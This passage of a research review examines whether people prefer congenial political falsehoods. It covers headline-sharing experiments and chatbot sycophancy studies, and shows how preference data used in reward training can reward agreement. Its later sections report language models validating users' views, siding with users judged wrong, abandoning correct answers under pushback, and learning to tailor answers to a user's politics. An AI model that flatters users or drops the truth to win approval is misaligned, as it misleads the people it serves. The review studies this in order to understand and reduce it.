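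Participants asked to judge accuracy rated true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, and congenial headlines only 10.1 points more often than uncongenial ones. Those asked what they would share chose true headlines 5.9 points more often than false ones, and congenial headlines 19.3 points more often than uncongenial ones. One false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 migrants with suicide vests. About 16% of Republicans rated it accurate, but 51% would have considered sharing it.

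Because the headlines were balanced, these averages can also be used to compare a congenial falsehood with an uncongenial truth, the choice facing a chatbot user with a false belief. Participants judging accuracy accepted the uncongenial truth about 46 points more often (55.9 − 10.1). Participants thinking about sharing favoured the congenial falsehood by about 13 points (19.3 − 5.9). The headlines and participants were similar in both cases, and the order reversed because the question was different.

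Pennycook and colleagues attribute the sharing of false political news to inattention, rather than to people knowingly putting their party ahead of the truth. When they asked participants how important it was to share only accurate content, the most common answer was "extremely important". They argue that people value accuracy, but social media draws their attention to other things, such as pleasing followers or showing which group they belong to.

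To test this, the researchers asked some participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before starting. If people knowingly prefer partisanship to truth, the rating should make no difference. In two experiments, it made participants less willing to share false headlines and did not change their willingness to share true ones. Asking people how funny a headline was had no such effect. The researchers then sent a similar accuracy question in private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The quality of the news these users shared improved.

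Another experiment, with 710 people, tried to measure how much each motive contributes. Some participants had to judge each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding whether to share it. This procedure eliminated 51% of the sharing of false headlines, which Pennycook and colleagues attribute to inattention. Another 33% came from people who mistook the false headlines for accurate ones. Only 16% came from people willing to share a headline they considered inaccurate. That last figure is probably somewhat low, since it is awkward to call a headline false and then say you would share it.

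A single accuracy reminder reduces the sharing of false headlines much less than a question about every headline does. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 relevant experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts lowered the average intention to share false headlines by about 10%, from 0.34 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the intention to share true headlines stayed near 0.40. The paper also reports a 72% improvement in discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines, but that gap was tiny to begin with. The effect was smaller in representative samples than among Mechanical Turk workers.

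In *The Effects of Accuracy Salience and Affective Polarization on Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Byles and colleagues, a group of undergraduates working with the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, tested the two explanations against each other. Participants first played a game with a supposed partner from the other party, who gave them either $8 out of $10 or nothing. Some then rated the accuracy of one headline, and everyone said how likely they were to share a set of true and false stories. The generous partner reduced hostility towards the other party but didn't measurably reduce how likely people were to share false news. Rating a headline's accuracy widened the gap between how likely people were to share true and false stories by 0.14 points on a six-point scale.

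These results give only weak support to the inattention explanation. The game shifted feelings by about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with years of dislike. The accuracy question worked among the 785 participants who said they shared political news online, but not in the broader sample that the researchers had originally planned to analyse. The clearest pattern in the data is that participants were more willing to share congenial headlines than uncongenial ones. The difference was about one point, roughly seven times the effect of the accuracy question, and it was nearly the same for false headlines as for true ones.

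The two explanations are also easier to reconcile than their supporters sometimes suggest. People who aren't thinking about whether a political story is accurate are often thinking about which side it helps. Osmundsen and colleagues describe that partisan focus, and Pennycook and colleagues describe what happens when attention shifts to accuracy. They disagree about how much false news people would still share if they always considered the truth first. The 16% figure suggests they would share little, but the modest effect of the reminders suggests that this is hard to test outside an experiment.

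### Paying people to be right and paying them to please

People share news for reasons besides believing it, so it helps to look at belief separately. Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans whose main task was judging whether political headlines were accurate. The 16 headlines, half of them true, were ones that Democrats and Republicans had rated very differently in an earlier test. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers, and independent fact-checkers decided what was correct.

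In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16 and reduced partisan bias by 31%. The researchers define partisan bias as the number of congenial headlines a person accepts minus the number of uncongenial ones. Across the experiments, payment reduced this bias by about 30%, close to Graham's average for payment in surveys but less than the early survey experiments found. The pooled results for 2,092 people show where the reduction came from.

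| Type of headline | Rated accurate without payment | Rated accurate with payment |
|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | 62% | 67% |
| True, uncongenial | 37% | 52% |
| False, congenial | 32% | 31% |
| False, uncongenial | 12% | 16% |

Most of the improvement came from people accepting more true news that suited the other party, though they also accepted somewhat more that suited their own. Payment made no significant difference to acceptance of false headlines, whichever party they suited. If partisans had been knowingly endorsing congenial falsehoods, a dollar should have stopped some of them, but acceptance fell by only one point. Most participants also said they had been sincere. In the second experiment, fewer than 5% of those not paid for accuracy admitted calling a headline true or false because they liked or disliked it. People may be reluctant to admit this, but the payment result also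 suggests sincerity. Unpaid participants did carelessly dismiss true stories, especially those that suited the other party.

The middle rows of the table are the most relevant to a chatbot user choosing between two answers. In Rathje and colleagues' study, people who were not paid accepted uncongenial truths only five points more often than congenial falsehoods. Payment widened the difference to 20 points. In Pennycook and colleagues' study, the difference was about 46 points. Both studies asked about accuracy, but Rathje and colleagues chose headlines on which the parties disagreed. Asking people to judge accuracy therefore helps them favor the truth when a falsehood is fairly obvious, but helps much less when the parties already dispute the claim.

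Some participants may have just guessed what the fact-checkers would say. To address this, the fourth experiment included a group that wasn't paid for correct answers. This group read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content damages a person's reputation, and they expected to learn their score at the end. Their acceptance of uncongenial true headlines was 44%, compared with 35% among people who got neither the message nor the payment and 49% among those paid. Motivation seems to matter even when people aren't paid for particular answers. The third experiment tested whether people had been reacting to the names of news outlets. Payment clearly raised acceptance of uncongenial true headlines only when the outlet's name was visible, but the study was too small to establish that the name made the difference.

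The second experiment also paid one group to predict how their own party would react if they shared each headline. Participants in this group could earn up to a dollar for good predictions, and then judged whether the headline was accurate without pay. Another group could earn money for both tasks. Rathje and colleagues scored accuracy as the number of true headlines a person accepted minus the number of false ones. The average score was 2.0 with no payment, 3.0 with payment for accuracy, 1.8 with payment for predicting the party's reaction and 2.4 with payment for both.

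A reward model also predicts what people will approve of, whether or not it is true. The participants who predicted their party's reaction had a similar task, which made them worse at telling true stories from false ones and more willing to share congenial stories of both kinds. Developers usually want accuracy as well as approval, so the more interesting comparison is the group paid both for accuracy and for predicting their party's reaction. That group improved only about 40% as much as the group paid for accuracy alone.

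The comparison has limits. The drop from 2.0 to 1.8 wasn't statistically significant by itself, and the harm is clear only when all four groups are analysed together. The task presumably worked by distracting people or putting them in a partisan mood, and a reward model doesn't have moods. Participants also thought about only their own party, whereas a reward model learns from raters of every political persuasion. It would have to infer a user's party before it could predict that party's approval.

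### What people choose to read

Subscribing to news is a slower decision than sharing it, and usually has no audience. In one of the newsletter experiments by Chopra and colleagues, American voters learned about an official estimate that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Some then learned that the Boston Herald had reported only the job losses, and others that it had reported both figures.

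Among Biden voters, 18.1% signed up for a newsletter of the newspaper's articles after seeing balanced coverage. One-sided coverage cut this by 8.6 percentage points but made no difference to Trump voters. In a second experiment, the newspaper had left out a fact that favoured a Republican healthcare plan. Trump voters' demand fell by 5.2 points from 19.1%, while the drop among Biden voters was small enough to be due to chance.

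Every figure in those articles came from the official report. The newspaper misled by omission, so the experiments measure how readers feel about congenial selection of facts rather than congenial falsehoods. An earlier working paper from the same team, *Do People Value More Informative News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2020), comes closer to testing demand for falsehoods. The team surveyed more than 15,000 Americans and led some of them to expect more false claims from a news outlet. Those people did not want the outlet's news any less. This is evidence that readers tolerate falsehoods, not that they look for them. The result also deserves less weight because the team has since replaced the paper with the newsletter study, whose design isolates the motives better.

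Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2022), in *Do people demand fact-checked news?*, offered Democrats a newsletter about an economic relief plan, either with or without fact-checking. When the stories came from an outlet on their own side, fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate but had little effect on overall demand. It lowered demand among the most ideological Democrats, who apparently expected fact-checking to remove something they wanted to read, though they may not have thought of it as false.

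People often don't see themselves as wanting slanted news. In the newsletter study, participants explained in their own words why they had or hadn't subscribed. Those who had seen the one-sided coverage mentioned accuracy less often and gave vaguer reasons. The researchers interpret this as a way of preserving a good opinion of oneself. It helps explain why most people can say that accuracy is extremely important and still choose news for other reasons.

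More encouraging evidence comes from an AI news app that Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built for *News Customization with AI*. Users could adjust how an article was written, including its complexity and amount of opinion, but not the event it covered. In large field experiments, most users wanted less opinion and more fact, although a significant fraction asked for politically aligned news. The preference for less opinion lasted, so people weren't just giving a respectable answer once and then ignoring it. Users who could customise their news read articles that better matched their stated preferences, and were more satisfied.

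This is better evidence about AI than any experiment with headlines, because people were choosing what a language model would write for them. But it doesn't test how users react when a chatbot contradicts them. It is easy to choose a setting labelled "more facts" before knowing what the facts are, and a user who sincerely wants a factual article about unemployment may still be annoyed to read that it fell. The app also offered different ways to present the same event, so its users never had to choose between a pleasing false account and an unwelcome true one.

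A field experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests that people value reliable news more when they are thinking about falsehood. According to *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, the newspaper showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche, fell slightly, but their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% immediately afterward. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher and the cancellation rate was about a third lower. Readers who had become more worried about fakes kept reading a source they considered comparatively safe. The experiment didn't involve partisan news, so it can't show whether they would have done the same if that source had contradicted their politics.

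The same person can therefore express different preferences through a setting, a subscription and a quick click. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, review research on online news and expect generative AI to make personalised news cheaper. They argue that whether readers benefit depends on how closely companies' goals match readers' underlying preferences. A company that optimised for the settings people choose in the news app would mostly learn to be factual, whereas optimising for what people share would teach it to be partisan.

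### Whether falsehood is part of the attraction

When people judge accuracy, they favor congenial true stories over equally congenial false ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they wanted falsehood for its own sake. Rathje and colleagues' participants accepted 62% of congenial true headlines and 32% of congenial false ones. When people decide what to share, they still slightly favor true stories on average. No study here found people choosing a story because it was false, although the theory that falsehoods make good tests of loyalty implies that some people should do so, at least in front of an audience.

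Falsehood has an indirect advantage because an invented story can be as flattering or as damning as its author likes. The false-news sites that Osmundsen and colleagues studied supplied harsher attacks on Democrats than any mainstream outlet did. Their readers may have wanted the attacks and accepted the falsehood that came with them. On this evidence, most of the demand is for congenial news, and people give less weight to whether it is true unless something makes them think about it.

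A language model can often satisfy that demand with true points that favour the user's side. But if a user asks why unemployment rose when it actually fell, the model has to either correct the user or repeat the falsehood. A user who is thinking about accuracy will probably accept the correction if the falsehood is plain, but may well reject it if the parties dispute the claim. A user who is just reacting, as people do when they share stories, is more likely to reward the congenial answer.

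## Whether chatbot users prefer answers that confirm their politics

People talk to chatbots in private, usually because they want to know or do something, so accuracy should matter more to them than it does on social media. But a chatbot user has often just said what they think, so a correction contradicts them more personally than an unwelcome headline does. To see which tendency is stronger, researchers have mostly instructed the same language model to agree with some people and disagree with others, then asked both groups how much they liked it.

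### Agreeing and disagreeing about politics

The most direct political evidence comes from three experiments with 3,285 people, which Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the model after researchers had instructed it to validate the participant's views, and another after they had instructed it to question those views and raise other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, which had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The researchers repeated this in a second experiment with 1,019 people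 and a newer model, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

People consistently preferred chatbots that validated their political views to ones that challenged them, and chose to interact with the validating ones. They also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both to take a side. Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts that people will judge sources this way when they can't check them. Asking people to give biased answers lower ratings, rather than to rate how much they enjoyed them, therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage of congenial answers.

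The conversations changed attitudes slightly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme after a validating conversation and 2.28 points less extreme after a challenging one. Validation also made people about 4 points more certain. The ordinary GPT-4o didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

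The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tested the effects of validation and facts separately. Some of the validating and challenging chatbots supplied facts for their side, while others only agreed or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, and validation made the conversation enjoyable.

This is mildly good news for chatbot accuracy. If people enjoy the validation rather than the selection of facts, a chatbot might please a president's critic by acknowledging that many families struggled while still reporting that unemployment fell. But the experiment didn't test that combination, because its validating chatbots took the participant's side throughout.

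People also seem to dislike disagreement when it is occasional and spread over weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, but users rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They may have objected to being pushed rather than to the content, since a chatbot that keeps returning to one side of an argument is tiresome even for people without strong views.

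In those studies, people answered questions about a chatbot after a conversation or a longer period of use. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* looks at smaller decisions. When 970 people reacted to ChatGPT responses that agreed with them, disagreed with them or gave both sides, they found the disagreeing responses least credible, and reading them led people to look for more congenial information. Another 495 people, choosing from previews of arguments, picked more that supported their views than opposed them. But when about 1,000 people wrote their own prompts, there was little sign that they were looking for support, and none that they were avoiding the other side. People favour answers that agree with them, but apparently don't go to a chatbot looking for agreement.

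### Validation in personal conflicts

The best-known study of whether people like sycophantic chatbots covers quarrels with friends, partners and relatives, and contains no political questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

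The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, had more trust in the chatbot that wrote them and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. After the live conversation, those who had talked to the endorsing chatbot were also 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", much as people in the political experiments saw validating chatbots as unbiased.

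The replies participants preferred in the imagined disputes come closer to congenial falsehoods than those about gun control, because they contradicted an answer that outside judges had broadly agreed on. But the forum's verdict was a moral judgement rather than a fact participants could check, and they didn't know what it was, so preferring the kinder reply did not mean rejecting a fact.

Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval, they compared endorsement with disapproval instead. Their results therefore show that people would rather be told they were right than wrong, but not that they would prefer a flattering chatbot to the one they already use.

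Hall and Hart (2026) compared a validating chatbot, a challenging one and a popular model without special instructions in an experiment on relationship problems with 438 people. Lee (2026) reports the results in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were keener to use it again, although those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies and felt they had learned more. The popular model scored about the same as the validating chatbot. If ordinary chatbots already validate people that much, developers may gain nothing by making them more agreeable.

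### When more agreement stops helping

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that sycophancy can make people like a chatbot less. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, what the stock market would do and whether to support a public policy. People first said which way they were leaning, then either consulted a chatbot or didn't, and then chose. The chatbot was either an ordinary model or the same model instructed to be more sycophantic.

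The ordinary model was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. The extra instructions raised this gap to 59 points, and users rated the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. In a choice that had real consequences for them, users were also less willing to use the same chatbot for a later decision, though the evidence for this difference is weaker.

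The study also tested whether flattery widens disagreement. Compared with no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed beforehand had expected chatbot advice to widen it. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but didn't significantly widen it. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. On decisions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate.

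To check whether their chatbot resembled those on the market, they then sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. They conclude that market forces aren't making chatbots more sycophantic, and suggest that current models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

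The lack of a trend is reassuring about the future but provides little evidence about how models became this agreeable. Sycophancy would also have stopped rising if developers had already used people's ratings to find the level of agreement that users like best. The study's findings are therefore consistent with preference training having made models too agreeable earlier.

Satisfaction also levels off when people discuss public policy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each talked to one of four versions of the same OpenAI model: an ordinary one, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one and one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared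 with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, although with about 50 people per version the study could easily have missed a small difference.

In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right on 81.9% of questions, the ordinary version on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%. The participants never saw those questions. They discussed policies on which reasonable people differ, so their preferences don't show that people would choose a chatbot that gives in over one that tells the truth. Naveed and Fain say that they can't tell whether users would prefer less accurate answers.

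The results also cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the chatbot expressed it, because the chatbot's instructions changed both. Of the three ratings, respect had the largest gap, averaging 3.66 for the accuracy-first version and 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one, even though the accuracy-first instructions asked for politeness. This suggests that manner was part of the problem, and that a gentler way of disagreeing might have recovered some of the lost satisfaction.

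### Partisans and neutral answers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge single political answers rather than conversations. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, who compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left.

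The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance. People found the resulting answers less biased, better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to consider using the model that produced them. Andrew Hall adds in his own article, *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, that Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but that both groups liked neutral answers most.

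Neutral answers won, so partisans don't simply want to hear their own side. But a neutral answer isn't an uncongenial one. When the researchers asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, one neutral answer gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states disagree, so supporters and opponents could each find their own case stated fairly. A chatbot instructed to challenge the user doesn't offer that. The answers in this study also didn't contradict anything participants had just said, because participants were judging replies to set questions.

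Neutrality is also less helpful when a question has a factual answer. If one voter thinks unemployment rose under a president and another thinks it fell, an answer that gives both views equal weight will seem fair to both and mislead anyone who doesn't know the figures. Readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers favour a similar compromise. Andrew Hall told Harrison that the answers users consider neutral may differ from the factually correct ones.

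Andrew Hall suspects that people's considered judgements differ from what they reward in the moment. He mentions research suggesting that users prefer personalised chatbots that share their political views, even though those chatbots leave them less informed. This would be very relevant here, because it would show people rewarding the chatbot that taught them less. But he describes the research in a single sentence, without figures or details of the design, so it is unclear whether "less informed" means that users came away believing something false or only that they missed some true points from the other side.

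### How the designs explain the different results

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from what each one compared.

| Study | Versions compared | What people judged | Was there a fact to get wrong? | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje, Ye and colleagues | Validating and challenging | Political conversations | No, the questions were about attitudes | Validating |
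| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing and disapproving | Single replies and conversations about personal conflicts | No, but outside judges agreed on a verdict | Endorsing |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary and more sycophantic | Conversations before a decision | In some of the tasks | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first, ordinary and two sycophantic versions | Policy conversations | No | All the others over accuracy-first |
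| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral | Single political answers | Not by design | Neutral |

The results of the conversation studies are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then levels off or falls. Chatbots that challenge users agree least and are rated poorly, while ordinary chatbots already agree often. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary version gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, on questions where ignoring that view would produce a match about 50% of the time. People can therefore like agreement without wanting more of it than they get now. In preference training, ratings probably strongly discourage a model from becoming more willing to contradict people, but only weakly encourage it, if at all, to flatter them more.

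The level at which agreement stops helping may depend on how much being wrong would affect the user. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were about to make a decision, and an adviser that only repeats your own opinion is little use for that. Someone who asks why unemployment rose under a president usually has no decision to make. As with voting in Robbett and Matthews's experiment, being wrong has almost no consequences for that person, so agreement might keep helping at higher levels. The policy conversations are evidence against this, since being wrong had no consequences there either, and people still didn't rate the sycophantic versions above the ordinary one. But those conversations were about topics like plastic bags and working hours, which don't divide Americans the way abortion does, and nobody in that study was defending a party.

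It also matters whether people see one answer or several. Someone who hears only from a validating chatbot is unlikely to notice what it left out, which may be why participants thought such chatbots unbiased. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's participants compared answers, and one-sidedness is easier to spot next to a more balanced answer. If this explanation is right, slanted answers should gain less from side-by-side comparisons than from thumbs-up ratings of single replies. No one has tested this by having the same people rate the same answers both ways.

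The length of the exchange seems to matter less. Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale when people read a single reply, and by 0.46 points after a live conversation. The comparison is rough because the single replies concerned imagined disputes and the conversations concerned real ones.

### The comparison that is missing

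None of these political experiments had users choose between a false answer that suited their side and a true one that didn't. The validating chatbots could support users' views with facts, and the balanced answers mostly addressed questions of value. The evidence shows that people often reward congenial answers, but little is known about what they do when the congenial answer is wrong.

The closest political evidence still comes from the headline experiments. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, unpaid participants only slightly favoured uncongenial truths over congenial falsehoods. Chatbot users might favour the truth more strongly, since a chatbot, unlike a headline, can explain where a figure comes from. They might also favour it less, since the chatbot is contradicting something they have just said.

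Researchers could use fairly ordinary methods to settle whether chatbot users prefer answers that confirm their politics. They would pick questions with an official answer that many partisans get wrong, such as whether unemployment rose during a particular term, and have people type the question in their own words. Each person would then choose between two answers of similar length and warmth, one accepting the false premise and one correcting it. Other people would choose between pairs in which the congenial answer was true, because otherwise a preference for the false answer could just be a preference for being agreed with. Researchers would then show everyone the official figures and ask them to choose again, to separate honest mistakes from a preference for confirmation.

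Westwood, Grimmer and Hall plan to measure how people react when the facts are clear. Hall told Harrison that people may see bias in an answer simply because it is presented as fact. If so, raters trying to penalise bias would end up penalising factual corrections.

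## How the demand enters human feedback data

A user's liking for congenial answers affects a language model only if a developer records and acts on it. Developers learn what people like in three main ways: they pay raters to compare responses, collect the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users leave in a live product, and track engagement, such as whether users come back. These methods differ in who judges the answers and whose beliefs a congenial answer confirms. Those differences largely determine whether a taste for congenial falsehoods would give a model a fixed political slant or teach it to tailor its answers to each user's politics.

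### Paid raters

A paid rater compares responses under the developer's instructions and may know no more about the subject than the person who asked. If an independent rater compared the two answers about unemployment, the one that accepts the false premise would flatter the user, who doesn't choose between them. It would flatter the rater only if the rater shared the user's false belief.

Some paid raters are not independent, though. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives the example of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who both talked to the models and judged the replies. Their choices went into HH-RLHF, one of the best-known public preference datasets.

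Research on sycophancy in such data mostly starts from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they estimated how much each feature counted in the crowdworkers' choices:

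P(a beats b) = sigmoid(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)

Each f is +1 if response a has more of the feature, −1 if response b has more and 0 if they don't differ. Each w is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the gap in reward written as a sum of features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

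Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the best predictors of which response won. It remained among the strongest predictors when the researchers varied the analysis, though it didn't always rank first. Truthful responses were also more likely to win. The effect of matching the user was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

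Those estimates hold everything else equal, which isn't possible when the user is wrong, because a response that endorses a false belief gains from matching the user and loses from being untrue. A 6-point effect corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. If truthfulness had the same weight, the two effects would cancel and crowdworkers would be equally likely to choose either response. So the regression is good evidence that crowdworkers liked agreement, but not that they liked it enough to choose a falsehood over a correction.

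Sharma and colleagues tested that choice separately, with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated the misconception, one response corrected it with an explanation, and another agreed as persuasively as possible. The researchers generated 4,096 candidates for the persuasive response and used a reward model to pick one. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that a language model rated as plausible. These crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so they had no claim of their own to defend. Some may have shared the misconception and others may have found the argument convincing, but the results don't show which.

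### Agreement in newer preference data

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined both users' claims and the responses in three public data sets. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model then judged whether the claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In tests, its judgments of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

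The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often the more agreeable response was preferred and how often the less agreeable one was.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | Real users of an open website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
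| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every data set, making up 40% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and 70% in Community Alignment. When the responses differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that preferred responses were slightly more sycophantic in four data sets.

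Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. Much of the preference for agreement concerns valid claims, which a model should agree with. This is a fair reading of the averages, but the exceptions matter more for political falsehoods. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was larger for invalid moral or interpersonal claims than for valid factual ones. It also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. In HH-RLHF, it shrank as the stakes rose, from 12.5 points to 2.9.

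One possible reason for the contrast is that Chatbot Arena's voters were often defending claims they believed, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were playing a part. But the data sets also differ in their prompts, their responses and the instructions people received. Some categories may also be small, and with 100 comparisons, the minimum for inclusion, chance alone could move a gap by about 13 points in either direction. None of the categories separates political claims from other claims, so a pro-life user's claim about abortion and a husband's complaint about his wife might both count as moral or interpersonal.

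An audit of people's choices can also miss sycophancy that does not come from those choices. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, a small open model. For about half of its preference data, the developers took the preferred response from a large language model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, assuming the larger model's response would be better. After training on the full preference data, OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer 32% of the time when a user objected, up from 12% before.

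The data contained no examples of a model giving in like this, and only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact. But the large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in, and OLMo 3 seems to have learned the difference from thousands of harmless-looking pairs. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs with the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. A sycophantic model is therefore not proof that its developers used ratings from people who like sycophancy.

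### Favouring the author and favouring oneself

Raters may prefer agreeable responses for two different reasons. Shapira and colleagues point out that a rater may pick the response that supports the prompt's author because it seems kinder, without sharing the author's belief. Or the rater may prefer whatever matches the rater's own belief, which is called self-agreement. If the rater and the author share a belief, self-agreement looks the same as a wish to please the author.

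In author-coupled feedback, the prompt's author and the rater always have the same views because they are the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that if self-agreement is an important cause, author-coupled feedback will produce more sycophantic reward models and language models than feedback from independent raters. This remains untested. HH-RLHF can't settle it because its crowdworkers judged replies in their own conversations.

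A made-up example shows how much depends on who rates. Suppose every author and rater is on the left or the right, and each comparison is between a left-wing answer and a right-wing one. Raters choose their own side's answer 70% of the time, regardless of the author's side.

| Who rates the answers | How often the author's side wins, for left-wing authors | How often the author's side wins, for right-wing authors |
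|---|---|---|
| Independent raters, half of them left-wing | 50% | 50% |
| Independent raters, 70% of them left-wing | 58% | 42% |
| The authors themselves | 70% | 70% |

If the rater pool is evenly divided and raters are assigned at random, the preferences of raters who share the prompt author's politics cancel out those of raters who don't. If 70% of raters are left-wing, and each rater picks the politically congenial answer 70% of the time, the left-wing answer wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of comparisons, whoever wrote the prompt. A reward model fitted to these choices would give left-wing answers a reward lead of about 0.32 on every prompt, and a language model trained on it would acquire a fixed slant to the left. It would give even right-wing authors more left-wing answers instead of flattering them.

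When users rate their own chats, the winning answer depends on the user's politics, even though the raters are no more biased than before. The reward model would score left-wing answers 0.85 higher for left-wing users and right-wing answers 0.85 higher for right-wing users, so the language model would do best by tailoring its answers to each user's politics.

Tailoring also requires some sign of the user's politics in the chat. Without one, a reward model could learn only the average preference, which would be balanced if users were evenly divided and slanted towards the majority if they weren't. But many political questions reveal the user's leanings. For example, someone who asks why unemployment went up so much under a particular president probably opposes that president.

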